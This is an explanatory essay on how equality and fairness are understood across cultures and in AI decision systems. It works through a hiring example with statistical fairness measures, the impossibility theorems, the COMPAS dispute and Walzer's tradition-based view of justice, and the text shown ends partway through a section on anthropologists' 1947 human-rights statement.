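# Equality and fairness across cultures, and whether fairness principles for AI can be agreed between them

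## What equality and fairness mean, and what an agreement would have to settle

Fairness is the standard people use to judge whether a distribution, or the procedure behind it, gives each person their due. Equality means that people are the same in some respect, such as moral standing, treatment, opportunities or outcomes. Philosophers have linked fairness and equality since antiquity. The two ideas have become a practical problem for artificial intelligence because companies and governments now use the same software to make decisions about people in many countries, and someone has to settle what would make those decisions fair.

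Suppose a company hires trainee engineers in several countries. It uses one AI system, built from records of its past hires, to score how well each applicant is likely to do in the job, and the highest scorers in each country make the shortlist. Even people in the same office could disagree about the shortlists. A recruiter thinks they are fair because every application went through the same model. An applicant who spent three years at home looking after a parent has a low score because the past recruits who did well rarely had such a gap, and she thinks the gap has nothing to do with engineering. A union representative notices how few women are on the list. A branch manager is annoyed that a long-serving employee's recommendation counted for nothing.

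### Four kinds of equality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) calls "equal" an incomplete predicate, because saying that two people are equal leaves open in what respect. Four respects matter for the shortlist.

Equality of moral standing means that every applicant counts for as much as any other. Most political theorists now start from this principle, although for much of history people took it for granted that some humans were inferior by nature. The principle doesn't settle whether everyone should be treated the same way. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished treating people as equals, which means showing them the same concern and respect, from giving them equal treatment, which means giving them all the same thing. A company that gives a blind applicant the same printed test as everyone else gives her equal treatment but fails to treat her as an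 equal.

Equality of treatment means applying the same rules to everyone. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, illustrates how this can go wrong with a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers. The rule is the same for everyone, but it excludes foreign applicants however fluent they are. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, whereas rejecting a well-qualified applicant because of her age would be direct discrimination.

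Equality of opportunity is harder to define, because people use the phrase for a range of views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* orders these views by how many obstacles they count as unfair. A formal view requires only that no law or open discrimination keeps anyone out. A meritocratic view adds that the best-qualified applicant must get the place. Substantive views also take into account who had the chance to become qualified. In the standard example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a society that used to recruit its prestigious warrior class only from rich families opens the competition to everyone and selects on physical strength. The rich still win every place, because the poor are too badly fed to be strong. The engineering shortlist has the same problem wherever a good technical education costs money. Because all these views share a name,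 nearly everyone can support equal opportunity and a hiring committee can still disagree about what it requires.

Equality of outcome means that people end up with the same amount of some good. Few philosophers defend it between individuals, and a company with one vacancy could not provide it. It makes more sense between groups, where it would mean that women reach the shortlist as often as men. The political theorist Anne Phillips defends equal outcomes between groups as an indicator of whether individuals had equal opportunities. On that reading, the union representative is pointing to evidence, because a shortlist with few women suggests that something went wrong earlier, in the schools, the advertisement or the records from which the company built the system.

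The company can have one of these without the others. If it keeps a single cut-off score, it treats everyone alike, but applicants from bad schools are at a disadvantage. If it lowers the cut-off for them, it moves closer to substantive equality of opportunity but gives up equal treatment. It could also reserve half the list for women, which would equalise the outcome between the sexes without addressing the difference between schools. Someone who believes in the equal moral standing of all applicants could choose any of these policies.

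### Fair procedures and fair distributions

A shortlist can be unfair because of how the company arrived at it or because of who is on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* sets out three ways a procedure can relate to its result, which the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Some procedures guarantee a just result. If the person who cuts a cake takes the last slice, the slices will be equal. In a criminal trial, the right result is defined independently of the trial (the guilty are convicted and the innocent go free), but the trial sometimes fails to produce it. When a coin toss decides who kicks off, there is no right result apart from the toss. Hiring is mostly like the trial, since some applicants would do the job better than others and the system identifies them imperfectly. Choosing between two applicants with the same score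 is closer to the coin toss.

A manager who ignores the applications and picks five friends might, by luck, pick the five best engineers. With software, the opposite case is more common, where the procedure seems fair but the outcome is not. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter on the philosophy of the subject, discusses this case at length. The usual procedural demands are that a rule be predictable, that officials apply it consistently, and that there be some reason for the distinctions it draws. An automated system can meet the demand for consistency almost automatically. It can meet the demand for reasons nearly as easily, because machine learning will find a correlation to support almost any distinction. So the recruiter's defence that everyone went through the same model is true, but it does little to show that the outcome was fair.

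But Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, who study the psychology of procedures, found that people often care more about whether an institution treats them fairly than about the outcome. The applicant with the three-year gap might well mind her low score less if somebody had read her explanation.

The recruiter also assumes that the system's standard of merit is neutral. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* discusses the political theorist Iris Marion Young's objection that when employers define a good employee, they partly mean someone who shares their values and follows their unwritten social rules. This is a serious worry for a company working across borders. If the system learned from appraisals written by head office, it will apply head office's standards of good manners, as well as good engineering, in every branch.

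### Shared concepts, rival conceptions and relativism

Because the word has so many meanings, the people arguing over the shortlist may be using it for different things rather than disagreeing. Rawls had an influential answer to this, which *Re-engineering contested concepts* (Brun, 2022) explains and then criticises. He distinguished a concept, which is the shared general idea, from a conception, which is one way of filling it in. Rawls's concept of justice rules out arbitrary distinctions between people and requires a proper balance between their competing claims. Rival conceptions differ on which distinctions are arbitrary. On this view, people who give different answers about whether a three-year gap is arbitrary, or being an employee's nephew, still disagree about the same thing.

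The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) notes that Rawls's distinction leaves room for people with rival conceptions to agree eventually on what makes a society just. Some philosophers are less hopeful and class fairness and equal opportunity as "essentially contested", meaning that argument over their proper use is part of the concepts themselves.

Brun's criticism matters more for agreement between cultures. Someone who presents an idea as the common core of all conceptions has usually reached it while working out their own conception, which tends to shape the idea. Early critics of Rawls, for example, rejected his concept of justice and kept the older formula of giving each person their due. Brun thinks people need much less than a shared definition to avoid talking past each other. Agreeing on some clear cases, for instance, can be enough. A recruiter who sold places on the shortlist would be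 such a case, since hardly anyone in any branch of the company would defend it.

Cultural difference raises a further question, and here two claims often get confused. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies in fact hold different moral views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) states it in a strong form, on which the disagreements are deep, widespread and much more significant than the agreements. Normative relativism is the claim that a moral standard is valid only for those whose culture accepts it. (Usage varies. Many philosophers call the claim about validity "metaethical" relativism, and Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, keeps "normative relativism" for the view that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who have a different morality.)

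Field research can support descriptive relativism but cannot establish normative relativism, as the branch manager's complaint shows. Suppose staff in one country approve of giving weight to a colleague's recommendation and staff in another call it favouritism. They may disagree about whether recommended people turn out to be better engineers, which the company could check in its records. Or both may want an honest engineer but work in different circumstances. Where diplomas are easy to forge, for example, a colleague's word may be the best evidence available. If they still disagree once these differences are accounted for, one side may still be mistaken, though perhaps nobody can know which. Or perhaps moral judgements cannot be true or false.

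Getting from difference to normative relativism therefore takes two more premises: that no amount of reasoning could settle the dispute, and that a group's standards have authority over its members. The premise about authority is harder to defend, because people belong to a nation, a religion, an ethnic group and a sex all at once, and the standards of these groups can conflict. Even if normative relativism is true, it gives the company little help with a post open to applicants from both countries, because knowing that a ranking is fair in one country and unfair in the other doesn't tell the company how to rank them.

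### Five levels of agreement

When people ask whether cultures can agree about fairness, they may have any of five things in mind.

1. **A word.** Every branch signs a recruitment code that promises "fairness".
2. **A principle.** Every branch accepts that an applicant's sex must not count against her.
3. **A reason.** The branches also accept that principle on the same grounds, say that all people have equal dignity because all can reason.
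4. **A measurable criterion.** They agree to test the system by checking that it shortlists qualified women as often as qualified men.
5. **A verdict.** They agree that the system treated the applicant with the three-year gap unfairly.

Agreement on the word "fairness" is easy to find. Researchers who mapped AI policy documents for the Council of Europe found that justice and fairness were the notions that varied least between regions and cultures, though this doesn't settle whether "fairness" has an exact equivalent in other languages. There is some agreement on principles too. Leslie and colleagues hold that most people place equality and non-discrimination at the core of fairness, and they point to human rights law and equality statutes. These laws are decent evidence of which principles governments have been willing to sign, but weak evidence of why people support them or what people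 would say about a particular shortlist.

People can hold the same principle for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes how some people have based equal moral worth on the belief that God created everyone in his image, while secular writers have appealed to human needs, the capacity to reason or a sense of justice. The secular writers have not agreed on a basis, and many egalitarians do not address the question.

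In AI, agreement breaks down most visibly when a principle has to be turned into a measurable criterion. Nearly everybody accepts that like cases should be treated alike, including Aristotle, who thought people very unequal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, discussing software that predicts reoffending, points out that this maxim supports rival measures. Applied to hiring instead, it could mean that applicants who are equally likely to succeed should get the same score, or that applicants with the same score should be equally likely to succeed. In most real conditions, a system cannot satisfy both demands for two groups at once, even though they sound the same.

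Agreement at one level also doesn't require agreement at the others. The union representative and an accountant might agree that the applicant with the gap deserved a place on the list, but for different reasons. She might think care work deserves respect, while he might think the gap doesn't predict engineering ability.

### Culture is not the same as country

Researchers usually compare countries, because surveys and laws are national, but their results are not necessarily facts about cultures. People who share a country and a language can have different conceptions of fairness. In 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, told his party conference that "fairness means giving people what they deserve", and that what they deserve depends on how they behave. The Keywords Project, which studies disputed English words, records that some commentators replied that fairness meant reducing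 inequality, while others accepted that the hard-working had earned more.

A country's reputation can also mislead. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from three AI models with answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire. Japan scored 4.07 and Germany 3.38 on the paper's scale, where higher means more individualist, yet all three models treated Japan as more collectivist than its people's answers indicated. The score is based on things like acceptance of divorce and low religiosity, so it doesn't settle how Japanese applicants would judge a shortlist, but it is a good reason not to guess. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) objects to using nationality, ethnicity or language as a stand-in for culture at all, because doing so turns cultures into fixed stereotypes.

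A view that is common in one country may also be common elsewhere. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports interviews with different parties to hiring, mainly people in Denmark who had dealt with one recruitment agency. Their idea of fairness heavily emphasized qualifications. This emphasis may be specific to Denmark, but it could just as well be how people in many countries think about hiring, and interviews held mostly in one country are not enough to show which.

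There are four competing views of how far cultures can agree on fairness. Some philosophers hold that fairness depends on a moral tradition, so people can judge the shortlist only by the standards of some tradition. Others think that all cultures share a core of fairness and differ mainly in how they interpret and apply it. A third, more modest view, which draws heavily on Rawls's later work, is that people can agree on the same principles for different reasons. Finally, some think the parties should instead agree on a procedure that sets who chooses the standard for the shortlist, who gets a hearing first and how a rejected applicant can appeal.

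## Mathematical definitions of fairness and why they conflict

Since the late 2000s, computer scientists have proposed many definitions that turn a principle such as "treat like cases alike" into something a company can measure. In 2016 and 2017, several of them independently proved that some of the most appealing definitions are incompatible, except in special cases.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a company to be trainee engineers. The groups could be men and women, or applicants from two regions. In group A, 60 applicants are qualified, meaning that they would do the job well, and in group B, 30 are. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. The company's screening process shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants in each group (its true positive rate) and 20% of the unqualified ones (its false positive rate).

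| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified and rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 8 | 14 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 32 | 56 |
| All shortlisted | 56 | 38 |
| Share of those shortlisted who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

A real company would not have the whole table, because it finds out how good its recruits are but rarely learns whether the people it turned away would have done well.

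### Measures that compare groups

In the formulas, *G* is an applicant's group, *Y* = 1 if the applicant is qualified, and *Ŷ* = 1 if the screen shortlists them. The vertical bar means "among", so the left side of the next line is the share shortlisted among group A.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means that both groups reach the shortlist at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

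The screen fails this because the rates are 56% and 38%. It also fails the looser four-fifths rule used in American employment law, because 38 is 68% of 56.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to demographic parity. The first is that a company could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from A and unqualified people from B, as long as the percentages matched. This could happen without any ill will if the company had plenty of data about A and hardly any about B. The second is that demographic parity rules out even a perfect screen, which would shortlist exactly the qualified applicants, 60 from A and 30 from B.

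They propose comparing only people who are alike in the respect that matters for the decision. Equal opportunity, as the name of a measure, means that qualified applicants have the same chance in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Equalised odds adds the same condition for unqualified applicants:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=B)$$

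The screen satisfies both measures, with 80% and 80% for the qualified and 20% and 20% for the unqualified.

Predictive parity reverses the order of the question. It starts from the people on the shortlist and compares how many of them are qualified:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

The screen fails this test, with 86% for group A and 63% for group B. A branch manager who noticed the difference would have a reason to take the B names on the list less seriously, even though qualified people in both groups had the same chance of making the list.

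Calibration is the corresponding condition for scores. If the system gives each applicant a score *S*, people with the same score should be equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) \quad \text{for every score } s$$

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use a stricter version of calibration in which the score is also accurate as a probability, so that in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified. They point out that without calibration, whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

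A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose 40 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, score above the cut-off, each with a score of either 0.9 or 0.6. If 30 of the A applicants but only 10 of the B applicants have the higher score, about 83% of those shortlisted from A and about 68% of those from B will be qualified, even though every score is accurate.

### Measures that start from the individual

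An applicant may not care much about averages. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define fairness between individuals instead: a system should treat similar people similarly. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be a number for how different applicants *x* and *y* are as candidates for this job, and let *M*(*x*) be the probabilities with which the system gives *x* each possible outcome. Individual fairness requires, for every pair of applicants,

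$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$$

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. When the only outcomes are a place and a rejection, *D* can be the difference between the two applicants' chances of a place. If two engineers are 0.05 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other must have between 65% and 75%.

The rule applies to people's chances of getting a place because a fixed cut-off would break it. However finely the company scores people, someone just above the cut-off gets a place and someone almost identical just below it does not. A lottery in which everyone has the same chance satisfies the rule, so the company also needs a goal, such as finding good engineers, and must pursue it within the rule's limits.

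Individual fairness depends on *d*, the measure of how similar two people are. Choosing *d* means deciding, for example, whether an applicant who spent three years looking after a parent is close to an otherwise identical applicant without the gap. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying this choice is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They imagine that a regulator would impose *d* or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. Two countries could therefore both adopt individual fairness, choose different measures, and disagree about whether the same two applicants should be treated alike.

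Counterfactual fairness is also about individuals, but it relies on a theory of cause and effect. According to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For an applicant from group A with the record *x*, this means that for every outcome *y*

$$P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow A}(U)=y \mid X=x, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow B}(U)=y \mid X=x, G=A)$$

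*U* stands for background factors that group membership does not affect. The arrow means that the analyst sets the person's group in a causal model and lets everything that depends on the group change with it.

For the applicant with the gap, the calculation has three steps. The company first uses her record to infer traits that her sex did not influence, perhaps her aptitude for engineering. It then changes her sex in the model and works out what her record would have been, maybe with a shorter gap or none. Finally, it runs the screen on that record. If her chances change, the screen is unfair to her.

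Deleting sex from the data would not achieve this. Other entries in an application often reveal an applicant's group, and deletion can even create a bias. In a car insurance example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the car's colour will overcharge them, while one that also knows the driver's race can correct for the difference in taste.

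One paper argued that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that claim.

### Why the group measures conflict

The hiring screen satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. A short calculation shows that a better design would not have satisfied all three.

Take a group with base rate *p*. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of those shortlisted who are qualified. Out of the whole group, a fraction *p* × TPR is qualified and shortlisted, and a fraction (1 − *p*) × FPR is unqualified and shortlisted. The ratio of unqualified to qualified people on the shortlist is therefore

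$$\frac{1-PPV}{PPV} = \frac{(1-p) \times FPR}{p \times TPR}$$

Solving for the false positive rate gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

This equation holds for any yes-or-no screen, whether a person or a computer runs it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used it to show that predictive parity and equalised odds conflict. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the first term on the right differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ.

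Suppose the company insists on predictive parity and raises group B's PPV to the 86% of group A, while still finding 80% of the qualified B applicants. The formula gives

$$FPR_B = \frac{30}{70} \times \frac{8}{48} \times 0.8 \approx 0.057$$

The B shortlist now has 28 names, 24 qualified and 4 unqualified. The false positive rate is 5.7% in B and still 20% in A, so an unqualified applicant from A is three and a half times as likely to be shortlisted as one from B. The shortlists are also further from demographic parity, with 56 names from A and 28 from B, compared with 56 and 38 before. Equal opportunity is still satisfied, because it does not restrict false positives.

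Even this compromise works only if the company can get better information about B applicants, since it has to remove ten unqualified people from the list without losing a qualified one. If it just raises the cut-off for B, it will probably lose some qualified people along with the unqualified ones. It might end up with 18 qualified and 3 unqualified people, which satisfies predictive parity. But qualified B applicants would then have a 60% chance of making the list, against 80% in A, so equal opportunity would fail as well.

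Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Their conditions are calibration in each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. The two conditions on averages are versions of equalised odds for scores. The proof is short enough to run on the example. Call the average score of unqualified people *x* and that of qualified people *y*. If the scores are calibrated, all the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, so

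$$40x + 60y = 60 \quad \text{(group A)}$$

$$70x + 30y = 30 \quad \text{(group B)}$$

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1.

The conditions can therefore hold together only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. When base rates are equal, the two equations become the same and have many solutions, the simplest of which gives everyone the same score. Chouldechova's formula for yes-or-no decisions also allows one kind of imperfect prediction. A screen that never shortlisted an unqualified person would have a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it missed some qualified people, but few employers have such a screen.

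Demographic parity also conflicts with the other measures. The share of a group that is shortlisted is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. When equalised odds holds and base rates differ, this share can be equal across groups only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the screen is no better than drawing lots. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that demographic parity, applied to average scores, conflicts with calibration whenever base rates differ.

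### The dispute over COMPAS

These theorems grew out of an argument about criminal justice in the United States. COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records from the next two years. They treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and counted the prediction as correct if the defendant was arrested again. A false positive harms the defendant here, whereas in hiring it benefits the applicant.

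| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its complaint on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe pointed to the bottom row and argued that a rating meant roughly the same thing for both races. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the program as calibrated and wrote, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that the reporters had failed to show racial bias. In its reply, ProPublica agreed that about 60% of the higher-risk defendants of each race had reoffended, but repeated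 that the program's mistakes affected the two races unequally.

Both sides' calculations were correct. Northpointe was defending predictive parity and ProPublica was in effect defending equalised odds, and with base rates of 51% and 39% the program could not have achieved both. Chouldechova considered a version of COMPAS in which 59% of the defendants rated high-risk in each group reoffended, and the false positive rate for black defendants was lowered to the white rate. She calculated that it would have to give a low-risk rating to around 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. Using a higher cut-off, as some critics of ProPublica suggested, did not remove the imbalance.

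The theorem shows why an imbalance was unavoidable, but the imbalance still does harm. Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which a high-risk rating brings the longest permitted sentence and a low-risk rating the shortest. If the two sentences are a year apart, ProPublica's error rates imply that black defendants who would not reoffend serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not. Criminal history doesn't fully account for the difference. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants after adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge.

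Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error in the data that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the base rates and the bottom row but has little effect on the error rates central to ProPublica's case. A more basic problem is that the records show arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to catch offenders of one race, both sides' comparisons could be misleading.

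### What each measure takes for granted

The theorems don't settle which measure a company should give up. People's answers often depend on what they think caused the recorded difference between the groups. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish between the qualities a decision should depend on, the data that stand in for them, and the decision itself. In one of their examples, an employer uses years of experience to judge how well applicants know the job. The applicant who cared for her parent has three fewer years on paper, which may or may not mean that she knows less.

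Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions about how data relate to the qualities they are meant to measure. Under "what you see is what you get", the data reflect real differences between people closely enough to rely on. Under "we're all equal", the groups are alike in the qualities that matter, so a large difference in the data must come from something else, such as a test that works badly for one group. Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If the data are reliable, it is fair to treat people with similar data similarly and unfair to force the groups to have equal results. If the groups are alike but the data distort them, equalising results between groups prevents discrimination, while treating people with similar data similarly carries the distortion into the decisions.

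Suppose the figures 60 and 30 for the trainees come from counting as qualified the people whom head office would rate highly after a year. Someone who trusts those ratings will see demographic parity as a demand to pass over good engineers, while someone who thinks head office underrates people from group B will see it as a reasonable correction. They may hold the same moral views and disagree only about how accurate the ratings are. So if two countries choose different fairness measures, that alone is weak evidence that they have different values.

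The disagreement can remain even when people agree on the facts. Friedler and colleagues allow for a second version of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. In Williams's warrior society, the underfed poor really were weaker than the rich. A better test of strength would not have changed the result, so anyone who objects to it has to argue that the poor should not be disadvantaged by their hunger. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) applies the same distinction to rankings, such as shortlists. It sorts methods for making them fairer by whether they aim for equal treatment or equal outcomes.

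Equal opportunity and equalised odds require a similar kind of trust, because they take the record of who is qualified as given. Kusner and colleagues object to this, using the example of policing. If a city sends more officers to certain neighbourhoods, more of the residents will have arrest records, and a system with equal error rates measured against those records will reproduce the pattern. Hardt and colleagues, however, emphasise a moral advantage of equalised odds. A screen is usually less accurate for the group the company knows less about, and under most other rules the inaccuracy harms that group. Under equalised odds, the company cannot use its extra accuracy about group A until it can match it for group B, so the inaccuracy hurts the company instead and gives it a reason to collect better data.

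Theories of equality of opportunity from economics and philosophy offer another way to compare the measures. The economist John Roemer, whom Friedler and colleagues discuss, argues that people should be held responsible for their effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth or for chance. These theories differ over what people should be held responsible for. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) describes work by Heidari and others that treats the statistical measures as special cases of such theories.

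By this reasoning, choosing a fairness measure means deciding what applicants should be held responsible for. Demographic parity fits the view that they should not be held responsible for any of the difference between the groups. Equal opportunity fits the view that they should be held responsible for whether they are qualified now, whatever the reasons. That is close to a meritocratic conception of opportunity and far from the substantive conceptions that are also called equal opportunity. Predictive parity is harder to match to a view about responsibility. It appeals mostly to the person reading the shortlist, who wants shortlisted candidates from each group to be equally likely to be qualified.

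Counterfactual fairness requires that applicants not be disadvantaged by anything their group membership caused. *Fairness in AI* (Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar legal test for discrimination, in which a court considers whether an employer would have acted differently if the employee's protected characteristic had been different. But the legal test holds the other facts constant, whereas counterfactual fairness lets them change. If a woman had a three-year career gap because she cared for her elderly parents, a court would imagine a man with the same gap, while Kusner and colleagues would first ask whether a man would have had the gap. The answer depends on who is expected to look after elderly parents, so it could vary between countries even if everyone accepted the definition.

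Individual fairness is the closest of these measures to the old maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Dwork and colleagues describe their approach as local because it covers one decision at a time, and they accept that solutions to separate problems do not generally add up to a just society.

### Replies to the impossibility results

One reply is that satisfying the conditions approximately may be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a system can come very close to satisfying all three of their conditions only if the data come close to one of the two exceptions. But the theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, and a company may accept a gap of several percentage points. Chouldechova found that letting the PPV for black and white defendants in the COMPAS data differ by as little as 5 points allowed what she calls a "quite large" range of possible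 error rates.

How far an approximate solution falls short depends mainly on the base rates. Suppose the company uses the same screen where 50 of 100 A applicants and 45 of 100 B applicants are qualified. It shortlists 50 A applicants, of whom 80% are qualified, and 47 B applicants, of whom 77% are qualified. Equalised odds holds exactly, and most people would say that demographic parity and predictive parity very nearly hold. With base rates of 60% and 30%, the same screen missed both by about 20 points. So a company using the same software could come close to satisfying all three measures in one country and have to choose between them in another.

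Other researchers accept that a choice is necessary and ask how to make it. Chouldechova suggests that giving up predictive parity may be best in at least some cases, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. That would equalise the errors but openly apply different rules to different people, which the recruiter who defended the shortlist would object to. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on the context and that the public's sense of fairness should decide it. In their survey, demographic parity came closest to matching that sense. This approach makes the choice less arbitrary, but a company operating in several countries may then need several measures.

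Kusner and colleagues try to avoid the conflict by changing what is predicted. They say that if the base rates differ because group membership has affected who is qualified, the company should predict only the part of success that group membership did not cause, instead of who is qualified. Under their assumptions this part is equally common in both groups. Equal base rates are one of the exceptions, so the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity disappears for this new target.

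This approach requires everyone to accept the causal model. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) presents this as a benefit, because a causal model makes explicit the assumptions that people would otherwise leave unstated, and warns that a measure that conflicts with the real causes can mislead. That is a fair point, but stating the assumptions doesn't make them easier to agree on. The company must also be willing to hire according to the new target. If bad schools have left some B applicants without the mathematics that engineers need, the company would have to teach it to them, because a target that sets aside the effect of the schools doesn't change what the applicants know.

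Ahn (2026) argues in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that fairness should not depend so heavily on any single formula. In Ahn's example, a hiring system that recommends every group at the same rate could still be unjust if applicants had no way to correct its results and people with disabilities had no part in developing it. Ahn proposes ruling out any use of AI that violates minimum rights, then comparing the remaining options on several criteria. The proposal is conceptual, and Ahn reports no trial of it. It would stop the company from treating a good score on one measure as proof of fairness. But if two versions of the screen both respected everyone's rights, and one satisfied equalised odds while the other satisfied predictive parity, the company would still have to decide which measure mattered more.

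## The view that fairness depends on a moral tradition

A company must decide who counts as qualified, or how alike two applicants are, before it can use most of the mathematical measures. According to the first of the four views, people can decide this only from within a way of life. "Treat like cases alike" has no content until someone knows what makes cases alike, and people learn that by growing up among others who hire, marry, inherit and care for the old in particular ways. A company that promises fair shortlists in five countries may therefore be promising something different in each.

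### What a job means

The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave this view its best-known form in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). *Walzer and Justice* (Reiner, 2025) traces his argument to the idea that people create goods such as medical care, honours and government posts together, and so give them a shared meaning. Even bread can be food, the body of Christ, the symbol of the Sabbath or a way to welcome a guest. Walzer holds that once we know what a good means to the people who use it, we know who should have it and why.

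He argued, for example, that Americans should receive medical care according to need. He kept arguing this while Ronald Reagan was winning elections on a promise to cut welfare spending, so he was clearly not inferring the meaning of medicine from opinion polls. He thought the conclusion followed from something Americans valued more deeply, a long life without pain. Earlier peoples, who had less hope of a long life and more faith in an afterlife, had different priorities.

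Walzer's main rule is that nobody should get one good merely because they have another, unrelated one. A rich woman may own a yacht, but she should not be able to buy a seat in parliament. Similarly, affection is a good reason to marry someone but not to give him a public office. Where people think of jobs as careers open to talent, an engineer who gets his nephew onto the shortlist clearly breaks the rule. But Walzer thinks the career is itself a modern idea that liberalism and capitalism produced. One could infer that an uncle who hires his nephew breaks no shared understanding in a town where families have always provided for their young through the family workshop.

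Walzer's view is narrower than normative relativism. As the philosopher T. M. Scanlon noted in *Local Justice*, in the London Review of Books, Walzer denies that principles for distributing goods could apply to a society that rejects them, but he does not deny that some other moral principles could.

The political philosopher Brian Barry objected that a good's meaning settles who should have it only if people have already built a criterion into that meaning. Some goods, such as prizes, have one, so anyone who thinks an essay prize should go to the neediest entrant has not understood what a prize is. But everyone in a company may see a trainee post as the start of an engineering career and still disagree about whether it should go to the applicant who is best now or to the one who would learn most.

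Ronald Dworkin, reviewing Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books, doubted that the shared meanings exist. Americans pay taxes for medical research and for some care of the old and the poor, but they also let the rich buy much better care, and Dworkin questioned which of these practices shows what medicine means to them. Walzer replied there that people can disagree within a tradition. Both sides of the American argument over racial quotas, for example, accept that jobs have something to do with talent and performance. He conceded that people from radically different traditions may have no such common ground. In that case, he wrote, "politics must sometimes substitute for justice", and they should negotiate a settlement rather than have one imposed on them.

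This second situation may be the usual one for a company with branches in several countries. If applicants from two traditions compete for the same post, Walzer's theory provides for a bargain that both sides can accept, but it may not determine which ranking is fair.

### The anthropologists' warning

Walzer's argument is about what principles mean, but anthropologists had earlier worried about who writes them. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* asked how the declaration could avoid being a list of Western European and American values. Melville Herskovits, who wrote it, argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals requires respecting cultures. He added that nobody had found a scientific way to rank cultures. He also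 thought that because standards come from particular cultures, a declaration based on one culture's morality would apply less well to everybody else.

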